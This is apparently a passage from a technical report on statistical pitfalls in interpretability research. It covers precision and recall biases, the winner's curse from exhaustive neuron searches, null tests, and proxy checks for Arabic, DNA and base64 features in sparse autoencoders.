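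This applies directly to codes, which are on or off. For neurons in the codebook comparison, a broader pattern can also change the threshold. Adding countries on which the code is inactive lowers the code's recall, so each neuron gets a higher threshold. Adding a word that activates the code but not the neuron raises the code's recall and lowers the neuron's threshold. Someone who extends a pattern while looking at a code's activity can therefore both raise the code's score and lower the neuron's.

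Oikarinen and colleagues applied their two sanity checks to 18 scores. One check removed about half of the positive labels at random, and the other roughly doubled their number by adding more at random. The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units for which it fell by more than 0.001.

They did this for real units in eight settings, including neurons in image classifiers and language models, and for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell for more than 90 percent of units in every test. The table shows results for real units, using this report's definitions of precision and recall.

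| Score | Units whose score fell: half the labels removed | Units whose score fell: labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| AUC, with the unit as the detector | 53% | 100% | Fails |
| Difference between means | 60% | 99% | Fails |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Passes |
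| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union is the number of tokens that are both active and marked, divided by the number that are active or marked. The area under the precision-recall curve also passed when the label was used to predict the unit's activity. When the unit's activity was used to predict the label, the result was inconclusive because the score failed for simulated concepts present in half of the inputs.

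Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Removing half the labels of a concept that makes up 0.2 percent of tokens changes the accuracy of a perfect detector by only 0.001, since nearly all tokens still count as correct. F1 does not count tokens that are neither active nor marked. For the months neuron, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60, F1 is 0.69. Removing half the labels lowers it to 0.48, and doubling the number of labels by adding random ones lowers it to 0.44.

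Real patterns may not make random mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real subclasses and superclasses, such as "animal" in place of "dog". They found essentially the same results, and precision still failed every time the label was too broad.

Using F1 instead of precision wouldn't change the ranking of codes and neurons in the codebook comparison, because at equal recall the unit with the higher precision also has the higher F1. Publishing recall too would at least help readers spot patterns that are too broad.

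Recall matters even when the pattern is perfect. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested sparse autoencoder features as detectors of a word's first letter, a concept that spelling determines completely. Features had high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few active features per token, and the reverse in those with many. The paper uses F1 as its main score for this reason. Comparing precision alone would have favoured the sparsest autoencoders.

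### Checking a pattern by hand

The most direct way to find out how far a pattern distorts a score is to read some of the tokens on which the unit is active. Suppose a researcher draws 200 of them at random and the pattern matches 150, for a measured precision of 0.75. She reads the 50 misses in context and finds that 30 are true cases, such as countries missing from the list. If all 150 matches are true, the corrected precision is

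(150 + 30) / 200 = 0.90

The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 0.04. In the formula, s is 150/180, or about 0.83, and f is 0.

Reading only the misses can raise the score but never lower it. To find out whether the pattern also matches text without the concept, she has to read some of the matches. Suppose she reads 50 of the 150 matches, chosen at random, and 45 are true. About 135 of the 150 are then true. Adding the 30 true cases among the misses, the corrected precision falls to (135 + 30)/200, or 0.825. The margin of error grows to about 0.07 because she has read only a third of the matches. Reading all of them would reduce it to about 0.05.

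These margins assume that the tokens are independent. Two hundred tokens from ten articles about the same war provide less information than two hundred tokens from different articles. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a study of peer reviews, where many of the pairs it compares come from the same paper. It computes its margins by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, rather than single pairs. An audit of a neuron could draw whole articles in the same way.

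It is tempting to estimate s and f once and use them to correct every unit's score. The formula can be solved for the true precision:

p = (measured precision − f) / (s − f)

But this works only if s and f are the same for all the units. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates across several models requires such an assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies error rates from one group of comparisons to another and calls the assumption "plausible but untested".

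An expression written for a code is unlikely to have the same s for a neuron. For example, the code and neuron that scored 0.855 and 0.63 both had a true precision of 0.9. If a researcher estimates s = 0.95 from the code and applies it to both, the code's score rises to 0.90 and the neuron's to 0.66, so the false gap grows from 22.5 to 23.7 points. The correction is also unreliable when s and f are close together, because a small error in either one then changes the result a lot.

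Each code and each best neuron therefore needs its own audit. With 200 fully labelled tokens per unit and precisions near 0.9, the margin of error on the difference between their precisions is about 0.06, which is small enough to detect a gap of 20 or 30 points. The labelling takes about an afternoon per pattern. Ideally, the person labelling wouldn't know which unit was active or whether the pattern matched. Tamkin and colleagues don't report such an audit, and it would probably do more than any other check to show how much of their gap is real.

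Checking recall takes more work, because the reader also has to find the rare true cases among tokens on which the unit is inactive. For image models, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) selects the most informative inputs to label and corrects for the uneven selection, which cuts the labeling cost by a factor of about 30 compared with random sampling. A method for combining the answers of several unreliable raters reduces the number of ratings by another factor of about 5.

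### Choosing the patterns

An audit shows how well a pattern matches a concept, but a researcher must also choose which concepts to test. Patterns written for codes, as in the codebook comparison, reveal little about the distinctions neurons make.

Writing the patterns to fit neurons would bias the comparison towards neurons instead of codes. If codes still scored higher on patterns written for the most interpretable neurons, despite this bias, that would be strong evidence in their favour. I think it's more likely that each kind of unit would do better on the patterns written for it. In that case, we could conclude that codes and neurons divide up the text differently, but not that either is generally more selective.

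Someone could also write the patterns from activity on one part of the text and score them on another, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. This prevents whoever writes the patterns from adding words just because they activate the code in the scoring text. It doesn't remove the advantage of testing a concept that the code was already known to detect. The same limitation applies to methods that generate a pattern automatically from a neuron's activity.

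The fairest option is to list the concepts before looking at any unit, using sets such as the 26 first letters, the months, and the countries in a standard reference work. The researcher then reports the best code and the best neuron for every concept, including those that neither detects well. This would support a claim such as "codes are more precise than neurons for 40 of these 50 concepts".

Using an independent list still requires deciding how narrow the concepts should be. "Years" might favour one kind of unit and "years beginning with 2" the other, so including both would be sensible. The audit is also still needed, because the pattern's errors can differ between units, as they did for the two month neurons. An independent list also requires searching the codes as well as the neurons, and because there are far more codes, they have more chances to match a pattern by luck.

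## What searching every neuron does to the result

When a researcher scores 49,152 neurons against a pattern and reports the best one, the reported precision tends to be too high. A neuron's score on a finite text is its true precision plus an error that depends on which tokens the text happens to contain. Taking the highest score favours neurons whose error was positive. The chosen neuron will usually score lower on fresh text, even if each neuron's score is right on average.

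How much this bias matters depends on the claim. Tamkin and colleagues claim that codes beat neurons. The bias raises the best neuron's score, so the real gap could be larger than the measured one, and their test is conservative on this point. But if someone runs the same search to show that a model has a neuron for months, the bias raises the score that supports their claim. If the best neuron for months scored 0.70, it would be fair to use 0.70 as a generous figure for neurons in a comparison with codes, but not to report a months neuron with a precision of 0.70.

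### How often an unrelated neuron looks perfect

Suppose a pattern matches 10 tokens in a text of 100,000, and a code is active on one of them. To match the code's recall of 0.1, each neuron's threshold has to be its highest activation on any of the ten matches. The neuron then has perfect precision if its most activating token in the whole text is one of the ten. For a neuron that has nothing to do with the concept, the probability of this is 10/100,000, so the expected number of such neurons is

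49,152 × 10/100,000 ≈ 4.9

About five unrelated neurons will look like perfect detectors. If the code is active on two of the ten matches, a neuron's top two tokens both have to be matches, and the expected number falls to

49,152 × (10/100,000) × (9/99,999) ≈ 0.0004

A minimum recall, such as the released program's 1 percent cutoff for codes, doesn't guarantee a minimum number of hits. If a pattern has 99 matches, a code active on just one of them has a recall of 1.01 percent and passes. About 49 unrelated neurons would then reach perfect precision, and the code could at best tie them. Requiring, say, ten hits would be a better safeguard.

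At a more typical recall, an unrelated neuron is very unlikely to score well by chance. If a text has 200 months and the code's recall is 0.6, a neuron must be active on 120 of them to match it. An unrelated neuron would have to be active on about 60,000 tokens to include that many months, and even the luckiest of the 49,152 would be active on about 45,000. Its precision would be 0.0026, barely above the base rate of 0.002. A neuron that scores 0.40 on such a pattern is almost certainly responding to something connected with months, though not necessarily to months.

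These figures assume that an unrelated neuron is equally likely to rank any token first, and that its first choice has no bearing on its second. In real text, many neurons respond to a subject or a format, so their strongest activations often come from the same article. Suppose all ten matches are in one article of 1,000 tokens, and each neuron's strongest activations all fall within a single article of that length. About 1 percent of the neurons will have theirs in the article with the matches. The expected number with two hits out of two is then

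49,152 × 0.01 × (10/1,000) × (9/999) ≈ 0.04

which is a hundred times higher than before. If the ten matches are in a table of 50 tokens, and the neurons' strongest activations are bunched just as tightly, the expected number is about 0.9. The winning neuron might be a detector of tables.

Repeated words also break the assumption. If a neuron's activation depends only on the current token, as it roughly does in the early layers of an untrained network, every occurrence of "August" gets the same activation. 200 occurrences then count as one independent sample, not 200. If the text contains 10,000 distinct tokens, about five of 49,152 such neurons will have "August" as their top token and detect it with perfect precision and recall. Finding a neuron that precisely detects a single word is therefore weak evidence that training produced the detector. A neuron is much less likely to match a pattern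 with twelve different month names by chance.

### The winner's curse among similar neurons

Luck also inflates the score when the neurons really do respond to the concept. Suppose 100 neurons each have a true precision of 0.60, and each is active on 50 tokens. The standard deviation of a measured precision is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07

The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 0.77. If each neuron is active on 5,000 tokens, the standard deviation is only 0.007 and the highest score is about 0.62. Statisticians call this upward bias in the highest score the winner's curse.

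The amount of text affects the overestimate much more than the number of neurons does. Searching 49,152 equally good neurons instead of 100 would raise the top score from about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 4.2, while using a hundred times as much text would cut the overestimate to a tenth. The overestimate also depends on there being other neurons whose true precision is close to the best one's. If one neuron has a true precision of 0.90 and no other exceeds 0.50, that neuron will score highest on almost any text of reasonable size, and its score will be about right.

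Matching the recall also slightly inflates the score. The threshold is always the neuron's activation on a hit, so the weakest active token is always a hit. A neuron with 6 hits among 15 active tokens scores 6/15, or 0.40. Leaving out the token that set the threshold lowers the score to 5/14, or 0.36. With hundreds of hits, the difference is negligible.

### Choosing on one half of the text and scoring on the other

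The standard remedy is to run the whole search on one half of the text, record the winning neuron with its sign and threshold, and then compute that neuron's precision on the other half. Because the second half wasn't used to make these choices, chance is as likely to lower the score there as to raise it.

In the example with 100 similar neurons and 50 active tokens each, splitting leaves about 25 active tokens per half. The winner would score about 0.84 on the first half and, on average, 0.60 on the second. The second estimate is noisier than one from all 50 tokens, with a margin of error of about 0.19. The researcher can reduce this error by swapping the halves and averaging the two held-out scores. But if the two searches pick different neurons, the average measures how well the search procedure performs, not the precision of any one neuron.

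A few details decide whether the second half is really held out:

- Whole articles should go to one half or the other. If the halves share an article, a neuron that won because of that article's subject will win again.
- The threshold should stay fixed. The neuron's recall on the second half will then differ a little from the code's, so the researcher has to report it along with the precision.
- In a comparison with codes, nobody should have used the second half to pick the codes or write the expressions. Otherwise the neurons get an honest score and the codes a flattering one.

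Testing on held-out text corrects only for neurons that scored well by luck. The score will be just as misleading on the held-out text if the pattern matches the wrong tokens, or if the neuron detects tables and months often appear in tables.

### Why the search doesn't cancel the bias towards codes

Tamkin and colleagues argue that their exhaustive search mitigates the bias towards codes. If it does so by finding neurons that score well by luck, the effect can't be large on a large text. Even if all 49,152 neurons had a true precision of 0.60 and each was active on 5,000 tokens, the best would score about 0.63. That gain of three points is small compared with the codes' reported advantage of over 30 percent. On a small text the gain could be several times larger, but the description of the experiment doesn't give the number of tokens.

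More usefully, the search also finds the best neuron. A fair comparison requires this, because it would make no sense to compare a good code with an average neuron.

The codes were also selected from a pool, one of 3.84 million codes, many of which may never be active. In the small finite-state network, only 13,855 of 200,000 codes were ever active on an evaluation set of 1.3 million tokens. If the language model used the same share, it would have about 270,000 active codes, more than five times the number of neurons. The real share could be quite different, since Wikipedia articles are far more varied than sequences of state numbers.

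With that many codes, some will look more precise than they are. Suppose each of 270,000 codes detects its concept with a precision of 0.60, and a reader judges each code by 20 independent examples. The probability that all 20 fit the concept is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, so roughly 10 codes would look perfect by luck. Scoring those codes on a large new text would show that their precision is only about 0.60. Luck is therefore probably a minor problem for codes as well, if the text used to score them was large.

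Choosing the concepts by their codes is the more serious problem, and it would remain with unlimited text. Suppose there are 1,000 simple concepts. For each one, the best code and the best neuron have true precisions spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, independently of each other, so codes have no advantage overall. A researcher writes patterns for the 50 concepts that codes detect best. On these, the best codes have an average precision of 0.985, while the best neurons average 0.70 because the researcher didn't select the concepts for how well neurons detect them. The codes appear 41 percent more precise, even though the researcher searched every neuron for every concept. Starting from the 50 concepts that neurons detect best would produce an equally large gap in favor of neurons.

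This example exaggerates the effect, because some concepts are probably easy for codes and neurons alike, which would shrink the gap. But the example shows that an advantage of the published size needn't mean that codes are better in general. Searching every neuron can't correct for the choice of concepts, or for an expression fitted to the words that activate one particular code.

If a researcher instead lists the concepts in advance and searches the codes too, the larger pool inflates the best score only slightly. The best of 3.8 million equally good units scores about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean by chance, compared with 4.2 for the best of 49,152. With 5,000 active tokens per unit, this difference is less than one percentage point, and scoring the chosen unit on held-out text removes it.

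### Significance tests that account for the search

To claim that a neuron for some concept exists, a researcher also needs to know how high the best score would be if no neuron were related to the concept. The usual approach is to repeat the entire search on a null, a version of the data or the network built so that the relationship is absent. Two recent studies tested the neurons of TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, against chance. Both used records from a hospital emergency department, with diagnoses as the concepts and the values in the network's layer outputs as the neurons. The first study derived the chance scores from a formula, and the second repeated the search on shuffled data.

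Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) examined 2,304 neurons. For each diagnosis, they ranked the neurons by mutual information, a measure of how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the patient has the diagnosis. The higher a neuron ranked, the higher its "surprisal" for that diagnosis. Its selectivity was the share of its total surprisal that came from one diagnosis. They then used a formula to calculate the probability of getting such values by chance. They multiplied this probability by the number of neuron-diagnosis pairs to account for the search, and by two to account for the two measures.

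In each of four prediction tasks, they tested the pair that did best on both measures together. Two of the four were significant:

| Task | Diagnosis group | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalization | Transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
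| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The neuron in the last row ranked first of all 2,304 for transport accidents, but its p-value is still 1, as it should be, because some neuron always ranks first. No rank can be significant in this test, because the smallest possible probability for a rank is 1/2,304 and the correction multiplies it by more than 2,304. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that the outcome depends only on the selectivity.

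They also point out that their formula treats scores as independent across neurons and across diagnoses. Diagnoses aren't independent, since cardiogenic shock is a kind of shock. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) replaced the formula with a permutation test and applied it to a newer, 24-layer version of TabPFN. They shuffled the hospital visits relative to the neurons' activations, using the same shuffle for every diagnosis. This kept each visit's diagnoses together but separated them from the activations the visit had produced.

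Knauer and colleagues used a max-statistic correction to account for the search. After each shuffle, it finds the highest score among all neuron-diagnosis pairs, and a real pair counts as significant only if few of these maxima reach its score. This suits the problem because it compares the best real pairs with the best pairs from shuffled data. Related neurons don't distort the correction, since they stay related in every shuffle. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons were significantly associated with a diagnosis and selective for it. Another method, which trained small classifiers on a few neurons at a time, missed the most selective pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that finding such pairs requires an exhaustive search.

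For a regular expression, the equivalent test would repeatedly shuffle which tokens count as matches, search all the neurons again, and record the best precision each time. This test can rule out luck, but on a large text a neuron can pass it with a precision too low to be interesting. In the example with 200 months, the best unrelated neuron scored 0.0026, so a neuron with a precision of 0.01 would be highly significant but useless as a detector.

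### Shifting the record instead of shuffling it

Shuffling single tokens also scatters matches that were close together, so it underestimates how often a neuron looks selective by chance. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with calcium imaging, which records a neuron's activity through the glow of a dye or protein. The glow fades slowly and an animal's behaviour changes slowly, so the two often rise together for a while even when they are unrelated.

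In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) simulated 500 neural signals and 20 behaviours, and tied each signal to exactly one behaviour, so 5 percent of the signal-behaviour pairs were real. Ordinary tests that treated every moment as independent found most of the real pairs, but only 6 to 13 percent of the pairs they reported were real, compared with the 5 percent expected from picking pairs at random.

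INTENSE instead uses a circular shift, which slides the record of the behaviour along the neuron's signal by a random amount and moves whatever runs off the end back to the start. This changes how the two signals line up but keeps the slow rhythm of each. In simulations with strong and reliable signals, 99 percent of the neuron-behaviour pairs that INTENSE accepted were real for continuous behaviours such as speed, and 92 percent were real for behaviours that are either present or absent.

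In real recordings, nobody knows which neurons are truly related to which behaviours, so Pospelov and colleagues estimated the error rate of their complete procedure. To accept a neuron-behaviour pair, they required a p-value below 0.001, more than 0.04 bits of information above the chance level, and usually higher activity during the behaviour. They then applied the same criteria to recordings in which they had destroyed the alignment between brain and behaviour, instead of correcting the p-values for the number of pairs. From the number of pairs that still passed, they estimated that 2 to 3 percent of the accepted pairs were false. In the intact recordings, from 16 mice over 64 sessions, 25.8 percent of neurons were selective for at least one of 17 behavioural variables.

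Studies of language models could use almost the same method. A researcher would shift each pattern's matches along the text by a random number of tokens, rerun the search with all its thresholds and filters, and count how many patterns still appear to have a neuron. If 40 of 50 patterns have one in the real text and an average of 2 do after a shift, about 2 of the 40, or 5 percent, are probably false. The shift has to be longer than an article, or a neuron that responds to an article's subject will keep part of its score.

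A pair can also pass all of these tests for the wrong reason. Running mice are also moving fast, so a neuron that responds to running will seem to respond to speed. When Pospelov and colleagues accounted for such overlaps, the number of neurons that seemed selective for several variables fell from 1,480 to 868. Similarly, a neuron that responds to any date would pass as a months neuron, and shifting would not reveal this. The researcher would have to test whether the neuron still prefers months when she looks only at dates.

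### Searching a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a version of BERT with random weights. It correlates components of the network's activations with whether a film review is positive, using 300 sentences, and many of the correlations have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these findings.

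The harder cases are those in which the effect is real but training didn't produce it. To detect them, the paper runs the same analysis on B networks with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper used 100 random networks in three experiments with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations.

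In the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The experiment on the map locations of places used a small Pythia model and randomized everything except the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers explained more, but their advantage over the random layers was much smaller than their advantage over guessing.

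A random network does well because it passes on a lot of information about which words it received. This matters especially for regular expressions, which are usually rules about which words or characters are present. The "August" example shows how a neuron can detect a word without any training. However, a probe combines hundreds of neurons and learns how much weight to give each, so single neurons in a random network should do considerably worse than these probes did. It is easy to measure how much worse by searching 20 random copies of the model for the best neuron on each pattern and comparing those neurons with the trained model's best.

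*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other nulls, including a random rotation of a layer's activations, which suits neuron searches especially well. The rotated layer contains the same information, but each new coordinate is a random mixture of the old neurons. If the best rotated coordinate detects months as precisely as the best neuron, the layer represents months but has no special neuron for them. This would be a valuable check on the codebook comparison, because the released program searches block outputs, where there is less reason to expect individual neurons to have distinct roles. If rotation didn't change the best neurons' precision, the comparison would be between codes and arbitrary directions.

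### When many neurons could have won

A neuron found by a search can also predict the concept reliably on new text and still not be *the* neuron for the concept. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a very small set of neurons predicts when a language model will hallucinate, that is, state something false or unsupported. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They counted each hidden value in the MLP blocks as a neuron, which gave 348,160 candidates.

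The model answered each question ten times. The researchers kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using the neurons' activity. The classifier's penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the few neurons with nonzero weights are selected. In Gemma 3 4B, this selected between 4 and 10 neurons for each of three sets of questions. On new questions, the classifier predicted well for biomedical questions (AUC 0.974) and general trivia (0.811), but less well for questions taken from web searches (0.628).

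The choice of neurons was much less stable than the predictions:

- Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with a neuron that the classifier had left out.
- When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the average overlap between two selections was between 0.45 and 0.69, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either selection. At 0.47, two selections of ten neurons share about six. They used only five resamples per question set, so these averages are rough.
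- A different penalty, which spreads weight over related neurons instead of picking one, ranked at most a quarter of the selected neurons among its own top choices.
- No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Yet a classifier trained on the trivia questions worked well on the biomedical ones, with an AUC of 0.868.

The penalty explains much of this. If several neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier needs only one of them, and small differences in the data determine which one it keeps.

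Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons affect the model's answers. Switching off nine of them lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. The drop from the selected neurons was statistically significant compared with no intervention. But it was only one percentage point larger than the drop from random neurons, and the reported test did not compare the two, so the evidence that these particular neurons cause hallucinations is weak.

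A search for the most precise neuron can pick an arbitrary one. If 100 neurons all have a true precision of 0.60, and sampling error is independent between the two halves of the text, the neuron that scores highest on one half has a 1 percent chance of also scoring highest on the other. Its held-out precision of 0.60 would still be correct. More text doesn't always help identify the best neuron, because two neurons that are near copies of each other will have almost equal scores however much text the researcher adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this kind of ambiguity is a deeper problem for the field than sampling error.

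Which neuron scores highest doesn't affect the claim that codes score higher than neurons, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to monitor or switch off the months neuron, because its near copies would keep responding to months. A paper that names a neuron should therefore also report the scores of the next-best neurons, their correlations with the top one, and how often the same neuron scores highest when the articles are resampled.

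## Arabic script and DNA strings in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues used proxies that give text a higher score the more likely it is to belong to the concept, whereas a regular expression only shows whether the text matches. They tested four sparse autoencoder features this way, for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a format that writes computer files as letters and digits. They also checked whether any single neuron detected the same concept as each feature.

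The model has one layer, with an attention block and an MLP block. The researchers treated the MLP block's 512 hidden values as neurons, measured after the nonlinear function sets negative values to zero. A neuron in this model therefore can't mark a concept with a large negative value, a signal that the codebook comparison could have missed.

### From a match to a likelihood ratio

The proxy gives a string s the score

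log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s) is the probability of the string in the training text as a whole, and P(s | context) is its probability within, say, a DNA sequence. A positive score means the string is more common in DNA than in text generally. Bricken and colleagues chose this score because a feature affects the model's predictions by adding to the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, so they expected training to favour features that follow log-likelihoods.

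To estimate P(s), they multiply the overall frequencies of the tokens in s. For DNA, they assume a random string in which A, T, C and G each have a probability of 1/4. Suppose "CATGG" consists of the tokens "CAT" and "GG", and each makes up one token in 100,000 (an assumed figure). Then

- P(s | DNA) = (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.00098
- P(s) = (1/100,000)² = 10⁻¹⁰
- score = ln(0.00098 / 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 16.1

"CAT" on its own would score 7.4, even in "CAT SCAN", so the researchers always score at least two tokens together when they look for DNA.

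A feature's activation on a token can also depend on the tokens before it, so the proxy is the highest score among several strings that end at that token. The score keeps growing in a long DNA sequence. For example, another "GG" after "CATGG" would add 8.7.

For base64, each of the 64 permitted characters has a probability of 1/64, and any other character has 10⁻¹⁰. Ordinary words score low even though they use permitted letters. Under this model, the eleven-letter word "information" has a probability of (1/64)¹¹, or about 10⁻²⁰, far below its frequency in English. A string such as "3F9A" scores high because it is short and its tokens are rare.

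For Arabic and Hebrew, the researchers used Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number and keeps each script in its own blocks of numbers. A program can look up a character's block, which makes it easy to estimate P(Arabic | s), the probability that a given string is Arabic. Bayes' rule converts this into the probability that the score requires:

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic)

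Dividing by P(s) leaves log(P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)), so the string's frequency drops out. The researchers set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character is in an Arabic block and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If P(Arabic) is 0.0013, an all-Arabic string scores 6.6 and any other string scores −16.4. For whole characters, then, the Arabic proxy is a yes-or-no rule that a regular expression could implement.

The scores in between come from tokens that contain only part of a character. The tokenizer often splits an Arabic character in two, and the second part may also occur in other scripts. To score such a token on its own, the researchers sampled its occurrences and counted how many were in Arabic script. If 5 percent were, the token would score ln(0.05/0.0013), or 3.6. With a cutoff at zero, it would count as Arabic wherever it occurred, even though 95 percent of its occurrences would be in other scripts.

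The proxy also makes the opposite error. Spaces and most punctuation marks aren't in the Arabic blocks, so when a feature is active on a space between two Arabic words, the proxy counts it as a false alarm. Bricken and colleagues found many such apparent false alarms among the Hebrew feature's strong activations.

### Precision at each level of activation

Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, so the feature's precision is about 620 times the base rate. Precision varies with activation strength, from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its activation is above 5.

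The following counts are invented, but they agree with the three published percentages:

| Activation | Active tokens | Arabic tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |
| Strong | 500 | 490 | 0.98 |
| All | 1,000 | 810 | 0.81 |

Here the weak activations account for 150 of the 190 false alarms. If the researcher ignored these activations, precision would rise to 0.95 (760/800), and the feature would lose only 50 of its 810 hits.

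A second unit might have a precision of 0.81 at every activation level. About one token in five would not be Arabic even among its strongest activations, and no threshold would raise its precision. Such a unit probably responds to two different things. Both units get the same score when every nonzero activation is counted, so distinguishing them requires the breakdown by level.

Looking only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be just as misleading. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing at high activations but respond to several at lower ones.

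Strong activations affect the model's behaviour more than weak ones, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the predictions is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. One can therefore weight each token by its activation. If the weak, medium and strong activations in the table average 0.5, 3 and 7, Arabic tokens make up 81 percent of the tokens but 95 percent of the total activation. Bricken and colleagues plotted the real activations this way and found that most of the total came from Arabic text.

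Weak activations are still worth examining, though. Bricken and colleagues suggest that inconsistent behaviour at low activations could mean that a learned direction is at a slight angle to the right one. They also trained a second model from a different random start and found a very similar Arabic feature, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the original's. The second feature was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. Since the proxy was the same, at least some of the original feature's weak false alarms are probably errors of the feature and not of the proxy.

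In larger models, weak activations can make up most of a feature's activity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first released in 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the resulting features became known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name because, most of the time when the feature is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge.

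### What one correlation can hide

Bricken and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.74 between the Arabic feature and the proxy, cut off at zero, over 40 million tokens. Unlike precision, a correlation also falls when the feature misses Arabic text. For a rare concept and a unit that is either on or off, it is approximately

√(precision × recall)

The months neuron, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60, would have a correlation of 0.69. If the Arabic feature could only be on or off, a precision of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.74 would imply a recall of about 0.68. This is only a rough estimate, because the feature's activation varies in strength.

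Some of the Arabic feature's misses follow a pattern. In a random sample, the feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another feature specific to Arabic script was active on exactly those five. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, the feature is typically active only on the second, while a different feature is active on the first. Other features in the layer may therefore represent Arabic text that this feature misses, even if its recall is low.

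The correlations for the other script and for base64 are lower:

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Likely reasons for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy misses DNA with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover part of the script |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also marks hexadecimal strings |

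Hexadecimal strings use only the digits and the letters A to F, all of which base64 permits. They have their own feature, so the base64 feature should be inactive on them, but they match the proxy and each one counts as a miss. If the base64 feature had a precision of 0.95, a correlation of 0.38 would suggest a recall of only 0.15, and someone who saw only the correlation could easily conclude that the feature misses most base64.

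### Reading the cases where proxy and feature disagree

To find out whether the proxy or the feature is wrong, somebody has to read the text. For DNA, there are four possibilities:

| | The text is DNA | The text isn't DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active, no match | The proxy is too narrow | The feature has a false alarm |
| Match, feature inactive | The feature has a miss | The proxy is too broad |

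Bricken and colleagues printed random examples from four activation levels, including zero. All ten examples with an activation above 6.0 were DNA. At lower levels, the feature was often active on text that the proxy did not match. In all but two of the disagreements, the text was a DNA sequence that the proxy had missed, so the proxy understated the feature's precision.

In "TGG AGT", for instance, the space is outside the proxy's alphabet. If the DNA model gives such a character a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, as the base64 model does, one space lowers the score by 23. With the token frequencies assumed earlier, "TGG AGT" would score −8.3. When the proxy misses such strings, the feature's measured precision falls, as it does with an incomplete list of countries.

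In another case, the proxy found DNA but the feature was inactive. The text was DNA, so the feature did miss it, but only briefly, as it became active on the next token. The researchers note that the feature may be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence, which seems reasonable because a few capital letters are weak evidence of DNA.

A reader checking the disagreements may also be tempted to change the concept. In "5'-TCT", the feature is active on the punctuation before the letters. Bricken and colleagues count this as correct because DNA should follow, but the punctuation itself isn't DNA. Counting it changes the concept from "this token is part of a DNA sequence" to "a DNA sequence is here or about to begin". Making similar allowances for every unit could make many poor detectors look accurate.

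Independent evidence supports the generous reading here. When the researchers subtracted the feature's contribution from the MLP activations and ran the rest of the model, its predictions of the DNA that followed got worse. The model was therefore using the feature on that punctuation to predict DNA. The researchers didn't choose the feature for this effect, because the autoencoder's training uses only the activations, not their effects on the model's predictions.

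Matches where the feature is active also need spot checks, because a puzzle made of the letters A, T, C and G could match the proxy and activate the feature without being DNA.

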